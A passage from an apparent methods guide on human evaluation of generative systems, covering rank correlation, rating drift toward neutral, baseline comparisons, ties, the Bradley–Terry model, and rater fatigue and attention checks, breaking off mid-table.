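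The researchers scored the ordering with Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order and $D$ the number in the wrong order. Five images make ten pairs, so a tau of 1 means that all ten are right and 0 means that five are, as one would expect from guessing.

| | New generator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Order by valence (tau) | 0.89 | 0.58 |
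| Order by arousal (tau) | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Average miss on valence | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Average miss on arousal | 1.33 | 2.03 |

A tau of 0.17 means that fewer than six pairs in ten were in the right order, so the baseline had almost no control over arousal. The average misses are harder to interpret on their own, but if the five targets were evenly spaced from −3 to 3, a student who answered 0 for every image would miss by 1.8 on average, less than the baseline's 2.03 for arousal.

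Researchers compared a newer system with the 2025 generator and three general image models. Twenty people rated 500 images from 1 to 9 without knowing the targets, and the researchers measured how far the average ratings were from the targets. For each of another 50 captions, they generated nine images with each system, using low, middle and high targets. They then counted how often the average rating moved in the right direction between neighbouring images, which would happen about half the time by chance.

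| | Miss on valence | Miss on arousal | Right direction, valence | Right direction, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer system | 0.62 | 0.72 | 87% | 84% |
| 2025 generator | 1.02 | 1.13 | 71% | 67% |
| General models | 0.93–1.04 | 0.90–0.99 | 54–61% | 52–59% |

The newer system won on every measure, but how the other four ranked on arousal depended on the measure used. The 2025 generator came last of the five by distance from its arousal targets, but second by how often it moved arousal in the right direction. The general models' images changed little when the targets changed, so their ratings may have stayed near the middle of the scale, where they were never far off.

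Checking only the order of the ratings has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how far apart they are. If a system's "miserable", "neutral" and "ecstatic" melodies score 49, 50 and 51 for valence, their order is perfect even though the scores barely differ.

Fitting a straight line to the ratings can hide the same weakness. Agres and colleagues played 24 listeners 39 excerpts from their pop program, three for each of 13 combinations of valence and arousal, and collected ratings on the Manikin. They then fitted lines to the average ratings at each setting. The fit, $R^2$, was 0.93 for valence and 0.86 for arousal, where 1 would mean that the averages lay exactly on the line. But $R^2$ does not depend on how steep the line is. If the program's settings run from 0 to 1 and the average rating is always

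$$\text{rating} = 0.3 + 0.4 \times \text{setting},$$

then $R^2$ is 1, although the music never gets below 0.3 or above 0.7. Researchers should report the slope as well, here 0.4.

Agres and colleagues found that listeners had trouble telling the program's most pleasant settings apart, and also its least pleasant ones. The arousal setting also changed how pleasant the music seemed, but the valence setting did not affect how energetic it seemed. Music meant to be very pleasant but calm seemed only moderately pleasant, and music meant to be unpleasant but energetic seemed more pleasant than intended.

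### Scoring by the name of the emotion

Galanos and colleagues had their system paint eight kinds of picture, from portraits to still lifes, in each of four emotions. For each of the 32 pictures, raters chose one of those emotions from a list or wrote in another. The rows of the table show the emotion in the prompt, and the columns show what raters chose.

| Prompt | Chose happiness | Chose calmness | Chose depression | Chose anger | Wrote in another |
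|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 36% | 24% | 11% | 4% | 25% |
| Calm | 8% | 62% | 15% | 2% | 13% |
| Depressed | 1% | 11% | 68% | 2% | 18% |
| Angry | 4% | 3% | 10% | 65% | 19% |

A table like this shows how a system fails as well as how often. About a quarter of the answers for happy pictures were "calmness", so some of those pictures had the right valence but too little arousal. Others failed completely, since the most common written answers for happy pictures were anxiety, disgust and fear.

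The list affects these percentages. It contained exactly the four emotions in the prompts, so raters could reach some answers by elimination. It also had no entry for fear, so a rater who found an "angry" landscape frightening had to write that in or choose anger. A list meant to test for anger should also include similar emotions, such as fear.

For many projects, it is best to ask raters both to name the emotion and to rate it on scales. In a study of animated speech balloons, 40 people judged 30 designs. They chose among six emotions or wrote in their own, and they also rated valence and arousal. Researchers can learn from the names that raters mistook anger for fear, and from the ratings that the right emotion came across too weakly.

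### Why average ratings drift towards neutral

Average emotion ratings are often closer to the middle of the scale than researchers intended. This happened with the animated text in *Wakey-Wakey* and with all six of Go and colleagues' music generators. The outputs may express emotion weakly, but disagreement between raters also pulls an average toward the middle.

Suppose that two systems each animate a word to look happy, with a target valence of 85. Ten people rate each word.

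| Word | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle sway | 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 63, 64 | 61 | 1.8 |
| Fast bounce | 85, 85, 85, 85, 85, 85, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 61 | 31.0 |

Everyone finds the swaying word slightly happy. Six people find the bouncing word exactly as happy as intended, and the other four think it is panicking. The two words have the same average rating but need different changes. The swaying word needs livelier movement, which would make the bouncing word look even more panicked to those four people. The bouncing word needs a clearer sign of joy.

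In general, if a share $p$ of raters see the intended emotion and rate it $t$, and the rest see something else and rate it $u$, the average is

$$m = pt + (1 - p)u.$$

When $t$ is near one end of the scale, almost any other reading lies towards the middle or beyond it, so disagreement moves the average towards the middle.

The ends of the scale can also pull average ratings toward the middle. If a melody deserves 90 for valence, raters who lean 20 points too low will answer 70. Those who lean 20 points too high would answer 110, but the scale stops at 100. If half the raters are in each group, the average is 85, even though their biases are balanced and the melody is as happy as intended. Raters who avoid extreme answers would lower the average further.

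Raters disagree about emotion often enough for this to matter. In a 2023 test of a method that rewrites prompts to make the image generator DALL·E 2 more expressive, people judged how well pictures matched an emotion and a piece of text. Their agreement, measured by correlation, was only about 0.31 to 0.39. If the correlation between single raters is 0.35, the average ratings from two groups of five will correlate at 0.73, so one picture can still easily score as more emotional than another by chance. Go and colleagues had between four and nine ratings per clip.

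People tend to disagree more about arousal than about valence. *Reliability of web-based affective auditory stimulus presentation* reports agreement of 0.73 for the valence of sounds and 0.51 for their arousal. A system can therefore seem to convey arousal weakly because its raters disagree about what "activated" means.

Many papers draw standard errors as bars around each average. These bars make disagreement look small because they shrink as the number of raters grows. With 33 raters, the bouncing word's standard deviation of 31 would appear as a bar of only 5.4 points on each side. A histogram of the individual ratings shows the difference between the two words, with one hump for the swaying word and two for the bouncing one.

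In *Wakey-Wakey*, the source GIFs scored further from neutral than the text did, so a general reluctance to use the ends of the sliders is unlikely to explain all of the text scores' drift toward neutral. But raters may well agree on the emotion in a GIF of a crying puppy and still disagree on the emotion in a drooping word. Each emotion's text received 66 ratings, two from each of the 33 raters. If the ratings for sad text clustered just below 50, the animation was too weak, but if they formed two clusters, some raters saw sadness and others saw something else.

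## Comparing a system with its baseline

An average rating of 4.7 means little on its own, so most researchers compare their system's outputs with a baseline's. They do this in four main ways.

| Design | What the rater does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Rates one output at a time | Roughly how good each system's outputs are | Differences smaller than a step on the scale |
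| Side-by-side ratings | Sees both outputs for a case and rates each | How good they are, with a sharper contrast | How each would have scored alone |
| Forced choice | Picks one of two outputs | Which one people prefer, even by a little | Whether either is good |
| Ranking | Puts three or more outputs in order | The order of several systems at once | How far apart neighbouring places are |

*Wakey-Wakey* shuffled the two tools' clips together and had people rate each clip separately. Side-by-side ratings make differences easier to see but exaggerate some of them.

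The number of pairs per case grows from one with two systems to 45 with ten, and *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (2020) calls paired tests impractical for comparing many systems at once. Ranking is more efficient, because putting four outputs in order settles six pairs. In best–worst scaling, raters pick only the best and the worst of a small set. With four outputs, those two choices settle every pair except the middle two. Bylinskii and colleagues describe another option, in which raters see many outputs and select all that meet some standard. The systems can then be compared by the share of their outputs selected, and each selection also records that a rater found the output good enough.

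### What a preference share leaves out

A report needs to break down a system's share of the votes by case and by rater, because different patterns of preference can produce the same share. If a new tool for animating words wins 70% of the votes against its baseline, every rater may have preferred it for the same seven words out of ten, which would mean it has trouble with the other three. The share would also be 70% if seven raters in ten preferred the tool for every word, which would mean that people's tastes differ.

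*EmoScene* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of images labelled for emotion and uses it to train an image generator. The study compared this generator with an older one, EmoGen, on 160 pairs of images, 20 for each of eight emotions. For each pair, three raters chose the image that better expressed the target emotion while keeping the scene plausible. The new generator won 74.7% of the votes overall and 88.3% for contentment, but only 15.0% for excitement. The paper suggests that excitement is hard to tell apart from other energetic, positive emotions. That would explain an even split, but not why EmoGen won 51 of the 60 votes for excitement.

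Counting pairs instead of votes makes a lead look larger. The new generator won 82.5% of the pairs by majority. If each vote goes to a system independently with probability $p$, the chance that it wins at least two votes out of three is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p),$$

which turns a 70% share of votes into 78.4% of pairs.

A system can also beat its baseline and still perform poorly. The new generator won all 20 pairs for anger, but an automatic classifier recognised anger in only 38% of its angry images and 42% of EmoGen's. The classifier may be wrong, but the votes can't show whether it is, because they only compare the two systems. *EmoScene* therefore also asked raters whether each of 100 images, shown on its own, matched its target. Raters said yes in 67.8% of valid answers, ranging from 76.2% for valence to 59.5% for dominance.

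A system's win rate also depends on which baseline it is compared with. *PrefGen* (2025) reports that its image generator, which adapts to a user's taste, won 97.33% of comparisons with one baseline and a little over 88% with others in a test with 50 online raters.

### Running a fair comparison

Researchers should list the eligible cases and draw from them at random before seeing any outputs. Bylinskii and colleagues allow an exception when a study must cover certain kinds of case, such as portraits and cluttered scenes. Researchers can then draw at random within each kind. The choice of cases affects the size of a system's lead as well as the fairness of the comparison. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that curated benchmarks, which reduce the variation between prompts, produced larger margins between systems than ordinary prompts did.

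Each system should get the same input and the same effort, including the same number of attempts. If the researchers pick the best of five outputs from their own system, they should do the same for the baseline. Equal treatment is hard to achieve in practice, as *Open-Form Geometric Style Transfer* (Elad, Metzer and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its system learns the style of an alphabet or a set of pictograms and applies it to new shapes, such as human poses. All the systems restyled the same sketches, but the new system trained on roughly 20 to 70 examples of each style, while most baselines used six examples and FontDiffuser used one. This is a fair test of what a user would get, since someone who owns a whole alphabet would reasonably use all of it, but it is a weaker test of whether the new method learns more from the same material.

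The next step is to hide from raters which output is new. Those who know or guess tend to favour the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call the good subject effect. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that the risk is greater when raters and researchers work in the same lab or company. Removing the systems' names may not be enough, so Elad and colleagues also showed all images at the same size to keep raters from identifying a system by its resolution. Layout can't hide recurring flaws, however, and raters who have seen a few of FOMM's broken letters will recognise others.

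Position also matters, because some raters favor one side of the screen. Choosing the sides by coin toss for each question removes this bias on average, but a short questionnaire can still be unbalanced. With 12 questions, there is about a 15% chance that the new system appears on the same side at least nine times. Elad and colleagues avoided this by making four editions of their 12-question form. Each edition showed their result on the left exactly six times, and the editions mirrored one another's sides.

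For example, suppose that 60% of people prefer the new output, and that being on the left adds six points to its share while being on the right subtracts six. It gets 66% in one edition and 54% in the mirrored one, which averages to 60% if equal numbers of people answer each. The editions also shuffled the questions and never used the same baseline in two consecutive questions. A link assigned each of the 32 raters to an edition at random, so the groups may have differed in size, which would leave a little of the bias in place.

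Before starting, raters saw a worked example with the right answers marked. It compared a letter from the reference font with the same letter in a plain font, so raters could learn the task without seeing any system's output. They then judged style, structure and overall preference separately. Raters preferred the new system to all four baselines on all three criteria, but each baseline appeared in only three questions, so its 96 votes per criterion all concern the same three cases.

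### Ties

If the form offers only A and B, a rater who sees no difference between two outputs has to guess. Adding an answer for ties avoids this, but researchers must then decide how to count it. In one comparison, *EmoScene* tested its generator against EmotiCrafter, which takes target values for valence and arousal. Raters chose the new generator 241 times, EmotiCrafter 58 times, and "tie/unable" 21 times.

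| Treatment of the 21 answers | New generator's share |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80.6% |
| Count each as half a win | 78.6% |
| Count only outright wins | 75.3% |

The team left the ties out, which made little difference here. But if 60% of answers had been ties and the rest had split 30% to 10%, leaving out the ties would have given the new system a 75% share, even though raters saw no difference in most comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win would have given 60%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing. The safest course is to publish the percentages of wins, losses and ties, as Elad and colleagues did with their "About the same" answers, and to choose the main measure before collecting any votes.

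The wording of the extra answer also matters, because "tie/unable" combines raters who found two images equally good with raters who couldn't judge them. In the comparison with EmoGen, the extra answer was "unsure", and raters chose a winner in 478 of the 480 expected votes.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, let listeners answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad" rather than forcing them to choose one system. These options recover some information that forced choice loses. For example, a system that wins often but also gets many "Both Bad" answers is only the better of two poor systems. Listeners had to submit this overall judgement before seeing six more detailed questions about the same pair and couldn't change it afterwards, so the detailed questions couldn't influence it.

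### Choosing the baseline

Almost any new system looks good against an outdated baseline. *SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes long reviews of a research field. In the main evaluation, AI judges scored the reviews out of 100. SurveyWeave's reviews scored 36.3 points higher than the published reviews from one earlier system, InteractiveSurvey, but those came from older language models. Zhang and colleagues also ran four other rivals on the same language model as SurveyWeave, which beat the best of them by 6.3 points. The second figure is a much better measure of the new method. Researchers who can't rerun an older system should at least say how old it is.

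A baseline may lose because it was built for a different task. Elad and colleagues compared their system, which was meant for any shape, with FontDiffuser and a second font generator, MX-Font, both made for characters. They also included two general image models, Gemini and GPT-Image, which are useful baselines because a designer without a specialist tool would probably try one. The *EmoScene* team, by contrast, reported a system called EmoCtrl separately because it needs a description of the content as well as an emotion. An automatic classifier recognised the intended emotion in 42% of EmoCtrl's images and 85.75% of the new generator's.

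To learn how much one component contributes, researchers can compare a system with an ablation, which is the same system without that component. In the automatic evaluation, EmoGen expressed the right emotion in 80.25% of its images. Retraining part of it on the new data raised this to 81.5%, and adding a component for brightness and saturation raised it to 85.75%. The raters compared only EmoGen with the finished system, so their votes don't show how much the data and the component each contributed. Elad and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also evaluated their ablations automatically, using AI judges. Outperforming an ablation doesn't show that the full system is better than other systems.

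Human work is a more meaningful baseline, provided readers can tell from the report who made it, because beating a professional type designer means more than beating a hurried amateur.

Some studies have no baseline. In one, three AI researchers rated SurveyWeave's reviews from 1 to 5 for how useful they would be to someone new to the topic. They saw no reviews by other systems or by people, because Zhang and colleagues didn't want relative judgements. The mean was 4.28, and no review scored below 3. But the raters were co-authors of the paper, knew that SurveyWeave had written the reviews, and completed only 25 of the 45 they were assigned. If the other 20 had averaged 3, the overall mean would have been 3.71.

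Zhang and colleagues present these ratings as a check on usefulness, not as an unbiased estimate. That is about right, because the ratings suggest that the reviews have some use but can't show that SurveyWeave is better than its rivals. The team already had other systems' reviews of 36 topics and could have mixed in a few, unlabelled, to see whether these raters gave every review a 4.

### The Bradley–Terry model

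When a study compares several systems in pairs, researchers often turn the choices into one score per system with the Bradley–Terry model, which the *FontCode* team used for its letter shapes. If systems $A$ and $B$ have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as $A$ pulls ahead. Turned round, the formula gives the difference that corresponds to a preference share $p$:

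$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of winning, so the difference is called the log-odds. If raters prefer $A$ to $B$ 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, and the difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. A 90% preference gives about 2.2. On this scale, going from 70% to 90% therefore takes a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 70%.

Suppose a third system, $C$, loses to $B$ 60% of the time. The difference between the scores of $B$ and $C$ is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With $C$'s score fixed at 0, $B$ gets 0.41 and $A$ gets 1.25, and the model predicts that $A$ will beat $C$ 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The model's main advantage is that raters don't have to see every pair equally often. The differences calculated from real votes rarely add up exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices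 most probable.

Those scores would differ a little with a different set of votes. To estimate how much, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* randomly resampled its votes 500 times, with some votes repeated and others left out, and refitted the model each time. It ranked one system above another only if the first system's whole range of likely scores was above the second's.

The basic model has no place for ties. Some researchers count a tie as half a win for each side, and others extend the formula. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) gives an extension by Rao and Kupper, in which

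$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \theta\pi_B},$$

where $\pi = e^s$ is a system's strength and $\theta$, which is at least 1, sets how often raters call a tie. When $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the original model returns. With $\theta = 1.5$, two equal systems each win 40% of the time and tie 20%. If $A$ is twice as strong as $B$, it wins 57%, loses 25% and ties 18%.

In that last example, $A$ wins 2.3 times as often as it loses, although it is only twice as strong. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes an alternative by Davidson that keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of strengths. In both versions, ties become rarer as the difference in strength between the systems grows.

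### When preferences are circular

Suppose Ana ranks three animated words $A$, $B$, $C$, from best to worst. Ben ranks them $B$, $C$, $A$, and Cleo ranks them $C$, $A$, $B$. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$, so no single ranking agrees with all three majorities.

The Bradley–Terry model gives every system a single score, so it can't represent a circle. Here it would give all three words the same score and predict an even split for every pair, as if nobody had a preference. A less regular circle is more misleading, because it produces a ranking that looks normal. Suppose that raters compare each pair 100 times:

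| Pair | Observed share for the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ against $B$ | 70% | 55% |
| $B$ against $C$ | 70% | 55% |
| $A$ against $C$ | 45% | 60% |

The model ranks $A$ first and $C$ last, although $C$ won more votes than $A$ when raters compared the two directly. Researchers can detect this by listing the observed vote shares next to the model's predictions. A large mismatch may be due to chance if there are few votes. If it persists with more votes, raters are probably judging different pairs by different qualities, such as smoothness in one and legibility in another, and separate questions about each quality would be more useful than one overall score.

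### Ratings or comparisons?

Researchers disagree about whether ratings or comparisons better reflect people's preferences. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, object to both as they are normally used. One of their arguments against ratings is that rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater truly values every story by system $X$ at 3.0, half of $Y$'s stories at 2.1, and the other half at 3.1. The true averages are 3.0 for $X$ and 2.6 for $Y$. If the rater always rounds up to the next whole number, $X$ averages 3 and $Y$ averages 3.5. This can happen only when the systems are less than a point apart, but new systems are often that close to their baselines.

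Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that giving everyone the same scale doesn't make their ratings comparable. One person may use only 0 to 10 on a 100-point slider, and another only 90 to 100. A within-subject design removes this difference in level, but someone who spreads their ratings widely still has more influence on the average gap between the system and its baseline. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that averaging is safe only if people agree on the best and worst possible outputs. Translators given a correct and an incorrect translation might agree, but stories have no equivalent.

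Comparing outputs in pairs has a different problem, which is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one. A system may win 70% of the pairs by a small margin and produce something unreadable in the other 30%. Many people would rather use the baseline, even though the system won most of the pairs.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking raters to read several outputs from each system, then estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system is the better writer. To test this, they had 90 crowdworkers read stories that people and four sizes of the language model GPT-3 had written for five prompts. The crowdworkers weren't told which stories were by people. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected larger models to beat smaller ones, people to beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model to tie. The results of their method matched all five expectations, while those of five-point ratings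 matched two.

The result is weaker evidence against ratings than it sounds. Raters scored the four models in the expected order, but two of the three gaps between neighbouring sizes weren't statistically significant. They also scored the human stories below the largest model's, which counted as a failure because people in an earlier study couldn't tell the two apart. But people may enjoy one story more than another even if they can't tell which one a machine wrote. The experiment also didn't include ordinary forced choice, so it can't show whether that would have done better than ratings. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge, their method doesn't measure how much better the preferred system is.

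In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues used six methods to evaluate eight texts, two from each of four language models. Two of the methods were spoken and written feedback. The other four were five-point ratings, yes/no judgements, forced choice and best–worst scaling, with five people assigned to each. GPT-4 came first and Mistral last under all four, but the two models in between swapped places under forced choice. With so few raters, the swap may be due to chance.

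The differences in time were clearer. Ratings took 26 minutes on average, yes/no judgements 33, best–worst scaling 38 and forced choice 61. Three of the five people who did forced choice found it tedious or exhausting. However, they had to compare every text with every other on ten criteria, which took 280 choices, while the rating group gave 80 ratings. Each choice took about 13 seconds and each rating about 20. Forced choice was slow because there were so many pairs. A study of one new system and one baseline has only one pair per case, so it needs one choice or two ratings.

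Comparisons can also reveal preferences that ratings miss. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found this with AI judges of speech. One judge gave about 85% of recordings the same score with and without added silence, but chose the version with added silence only 7% of the time when comparing the two directly. Another gave louder and quieter versions identical scores but chose the louder one 59% of the time. Any whole-number scale can hide a small preference in this way, including one used by human raters. The loudness result also shows that a sensitive test may pick up differences unrelated to the system's quality. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise speech researchers to watch for differences in volume between systems.

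Machine-translation researchers have moved from ranking translations to rating them. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a 2007 study found that people were slower and agreed less when they rated translations than when they ranked them, and the field's main competition relied on rankings for years. In 2016 the competition also tried ratings from 0 to 100, which ordered the systems very similarly. It switched to ratings the next year, partly because they also showed how good the translations were.

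For a new system and one baseline, forced choice is usually the better main test because it is quick and detects small differences. A smaller set of ratings of individual outputs can then show whether the preferred system's outputs are good, especially if the set includes a familiar reference, such as the still lettering in *Wakey-Wakey*. With many systems, ratings or rankings are much faster. If an occasional very bad output would put users off, raters should also see several outputs from each system together and choose the system they would rather use.

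## Fatigue, inattention and the choice of raters

Researchers who collect ratings or comparisons assume that raters look at each output before they answer. Some raters get tired or bored partway through, and a few never try. Their questionnaires are as complete as everyone else's, so researchers have to look for signs of inattention in the answers and response times.

### Four reasons why answers change

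Raters can lose concentration because they are tired, even though they are still trying, or because they are bored and no longer want to concentrate. Practice makes raters quicker and more consistent. Careless raters make no effort from the first question on.

| Cause | When it appears | Typical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | In the first few questions, then levels off | Faster answers and steadier ratings of repeated clips |
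| Fatigue | Builds up, and eases after a rest | Less steady ratings of repeated clips, and averages that drift |
| Boredom | Builds up, and eases when the task changes | Faster answers that use less of the scale |
| Carelessness | From the start | Very short response times, long runs of identical answers |

A single sign in a rater's scores or timing is rarely enough to diagnose fatigue or inattention. Raters answer faster with practice and also when they are bored, so researchers need to know whether a rater still gives a repeated clip about the same score. A rater who uses less of the scale may be bored or may have settled on a standard.

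Raters can honestly give identical answers to clips that are much alike, but the clips in *Wakey-Wakey* were not. Each rater saw 20 clips from the new tool and 20 from FOMM in random order, so the chance that any given ten in a row all came from the same tool is below 1 in 2,000. A rater who gave ten consecutive clips a 4 for aesthetics had almost certainly given the same score to intact letters and broken ones.

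### The fastest rater in *Wakey-Wakey*

The fastest rater finished Study I in 3.5 minutes, or about five seconds for each of its 40 questions. The average rater took 10.4 minutes, or about 16 seconds per question. (The paper mentions 20 questions when it reports these times, which would double the time per question, but it describes the questionnaire as having 40.) Five seconds is enough to notice a broken stroke but very little time to compare two movements.

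The researchers kept every response, which probably didn't create the new tool's lead. Because the clips were shuffled, someone who ignores them will give both tools about the same average. If a share $c$ of raters does this, a true gap of $G$ shrinks to

$$G_{\text{observed}} = (1 - c)\,G.$$

The observed gap in aesthetics was 2.37 points. If a tenth of the raters had clicked at random, the gap among the rest would have been about 2.63.

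Carelessness does more harm when researchers hope to find that two things are alike. If a team wants to show that its generated letters look as good as a designer's, inattentive raters make that result more likely because their answers obscure real differences. Careless answers also make emotions seem weaker, as untouched sliders do, because random positions average out near the middle of the scale.

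Fatigue was probably a smaller problem, since the two studies together took the average rater about 19 minutes. However, everyone completed Study I first, so any tiredness would have mainly affected the emotion ratings.

### How long a session should last

Telecommunication engineers have run long rating tests for decades. For tests in which people judge television pictures, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2023) recommends sessions of no more than half an hour. It also recommends starting the first session with about five dummy trials, and each later session with about three, to let people's opinions settle. Researchers discard the answers from these trials.

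Video researchers often follow this limit closely. *A Subjective and Objective Study of Space-Time Subsampled Video Quality* (2021) had 437 videos, each taking about 12 seconds to watch and score, so the researchers split the roughly 90 minutes of rating per person into three 30-minute sessions. In *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of High Frame Rate Videos* (2020), sessions lasted at most 40 minutes, with at least 24 hours between them. Others are more lenient. *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2019), which tested clips of up to six minutes, treats 1.5 hours as the point beyond which rating may cause fatigue and boredom, and spread its test over four days.

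These limits are mostly precautions, and there is less evidence about what happens when researchers exceed them. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* examined a long test in which people rated background sounds generated by different programs. Ratings rose by a small but statistically significant amount towards the end. A second test, on recordings of wind noise inside cars, had a similar result. The suggested explanation is that listeners got used to the flaws in the sounds rather than getting tired.

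People can also feel tired without doing worse. For *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), 239 first-year students took three versions of the SAT, an American college entrance test, lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. They reported more fatigue on the longer versions but performed better on average than on the shortest. This is only mildly reassuring for rating studies, because an exam has right answers and a score that students care about, whereas raters lose nothing if they stop trying partway through.

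Online tasks are usually much shorter than laboratory sessions because a crowdworker can leave at any moment. *Effect of Number of Stimuli on Users Perception of Different Speech Degradations* (Zequeira Jiménez, Mittag and Möller, 2018) divided 209 online listeners into three groups to study the effect of task size, and even the largest task had only 40 speech clips.

Another way to save time is to shorten the clips. *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment* (Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues, 2016) compared ratings of compressed videos lasting 1.5 to 10 seconds. People were clearly less accurate with the shortest clips, but accuracy was satisfactory at five seconds, which the researchers recommended over the usual ten. Five-second clips suit a looping animated word better than a melody, which may need ten seconds to establish a mood.

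### Ninety minutes of charts

In *Proteus*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a system that redesigns desktop charts to be readable on phones. They compared it with a simpler version that lacked its design rules. Twelve people with experience in data visualization each judged 67 cases, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The paper mentions no breaks, attention checks or repeated trials.

For each case, the raters saw the original chart and two phone versions. They first decided whether each version had displayed properly. If it had, they rated it from 1 to 7 for accuracy, readability, interaction and looks. Each rater gave up to ten answers per case and up to 670 in total, one every five to eight seconds. The longest sessions lasted three times as long as the ITU recommends.

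Accuracy is probably the rating most at risk, because checking a chart's values against the original is tedious. In one example, the simpler system's chart had roughly the right trend but the wrong values. A tired rater could easily glance at the shape and approve it. Proteus scored significantly higher on all four ratings. Inattention usually shrinks the gap between systems, so Proteus's true lead on accuracy may be larger than reported.

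The first question could have doubled as an attention check, since whether a chart has appeared is nearly a matter of fact. The raters judged that Proteus succeeded in 91.8% of cases. The 12 raters must have disagreed about at least one chart, because full agreement would have made the figure a multiple of 1/67, and the nearest multiples are 91.0% and 92.5%. Some of the disagreement may not be due to inattention, because the instructions also counted an "obviously incomplete" chart as a failure. A list of the disagreements, with their position in each rater's session, would show whether they became more common towards the end.

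### What random order does and doesn't fix

Liu and colleagues shuffled the cases separately for each rater, as *Wakey-Wakey* did with its questions. Shuffling spreads the effects of fatigue across systems and cases but does not make raters less tired.

Suppose that a rater's score for system $s$ at position $t$ in the session is the score it deserves, $q_s$, plus some drift, $d_s(t)$. With random order, both systems appear early and late equally often on average. The expected gap between systems $A$ and $B$ is then

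$$(q_A - q_B) + (\bar{d}_A - \bar{d}_B),$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average drift over the whole session. If both systems drift by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the gap is correct.

Shuffling doesn't correct for drift if the two systems' scores drift by different amounts. This could happen if raters get used to one system's flaws, as the listeners did with flaws in artificial sounds. In a study of animated words, for example, raters might get used to broken letters, raising the baseline's scores steadily by half a point over the session while the new tool's stay the same. With random ordering, the baseline would then gain a quarter of a point on average, reducing the new tool's true lead of 2 points to 1.75.

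Random answers late in the session do more damage. If everyone stops paying attention for the last ten of 40 questions, a 2-point lead shrinks to 1.5. Shuffling the questions still helps, because it spreads the loss so that every case loses about a quarter of its useful ratings. In a fixed order, everyone would answer the same ten questions at random, and the ratings for those questions would be worthless.

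Shuffling also can't even out order effects for items left out of the shuffle. *Wakey-Wakey* raters always scored the still font first, so if their scores drifted upwards during the session, part of the animated clips' advantage over the still font came from that drift.

When two raters see the same clips, showing the second rater the first rater's order in reverse works better than shuffling the clips separately for each. With 40 clips, one that is 3rd for the first rater is 38th for the second, and every clip has an average position of 20.5. A steady drift in their ratings then affects all clips' average ratings equally. The ITU similarly asks researchers to arrange the order so that the effects of tiredness balance out from session to session.

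Once they have shuffled the questions, researchers can measure the drift without collecting more data by plotting each system's average score against position in the session. If the gap between the systems narrows in the second half, the session was too long.

### Breaks and smaller shares

Breaks let raters recover, but they also make a long study depend on raters coming back. *A Multi-annotated and Multi-modal Dataset for Wide-angle Video Quality Assessment* (2025) divided 1,000 videos into 20 sessions of 50, with 24 hours between sessions, so the last session came at least 19 days after the first. Raters willing to do this may be unusually patient or interested in video. *FVQ* (2025), a study of face videos with 35 raters, used a tighter schedule that allowed two small batches per half day.

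Researchers can avoid long sessions by giving each rater only some of the cases. The 90-minute sessions in *Proteus* would have shrunk to 30 minutes if each person had judged a third of the charts. To keep 12 judgements per case, the researchers would then have had to find and train 36 people who know about data visualization instead of 12, though the total working time, and probably the pay, would have been the same.

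When cases are divided among raters, differences in the raters' generosity cancel out between two systems if each rater sees both systems' outputs for a case. But these differences distort comparisons between cases, so a team that wants to know which charts its system handles worst should have all raters score a few of the same cases.

### Catching inattentive raters

The simplest precaution is to prevent raters from rushing. In *FVQ*, the rating slider appeared only after the video had finished playing, so raters could still look away but saved no time by doing so. *FVQ* also tested raters on 15 videos after training, and only those who passed went on to the real task.

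Researchers can also repeat some clips without warning and compare the answers. Pinson and Janowski, in *AGH/NTIA*, built a video test around such repeats, with the same person rating the same clip three or six times. Repeats suit questions about beauty, where no answer is wrong but a sensible person should roughly agree with themselves. However, they are weak at catching raters who click at random. Suppose raters choose between the same two clips four times, and researchers reject anyone who departs from their usual choice more than once. Someone clicking at random would still pass 10 times in 16.

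Questions with an obvious answer are more efficient for checking attention. Bylinskii and colleagues suggest pairing a normal output with one that is deliberately and objectively bad. These questions should look like the others and appear at random points, so that raters can't recognise them. If raters are judging similarity of motion, the bad output could be a word that doesn't move at all.

The table compares three rules for such questions. It assumes two possible answers to each, and honest raters who get 97% of them right.

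| Rule | Random clickers who pass | Honest raters who fail |
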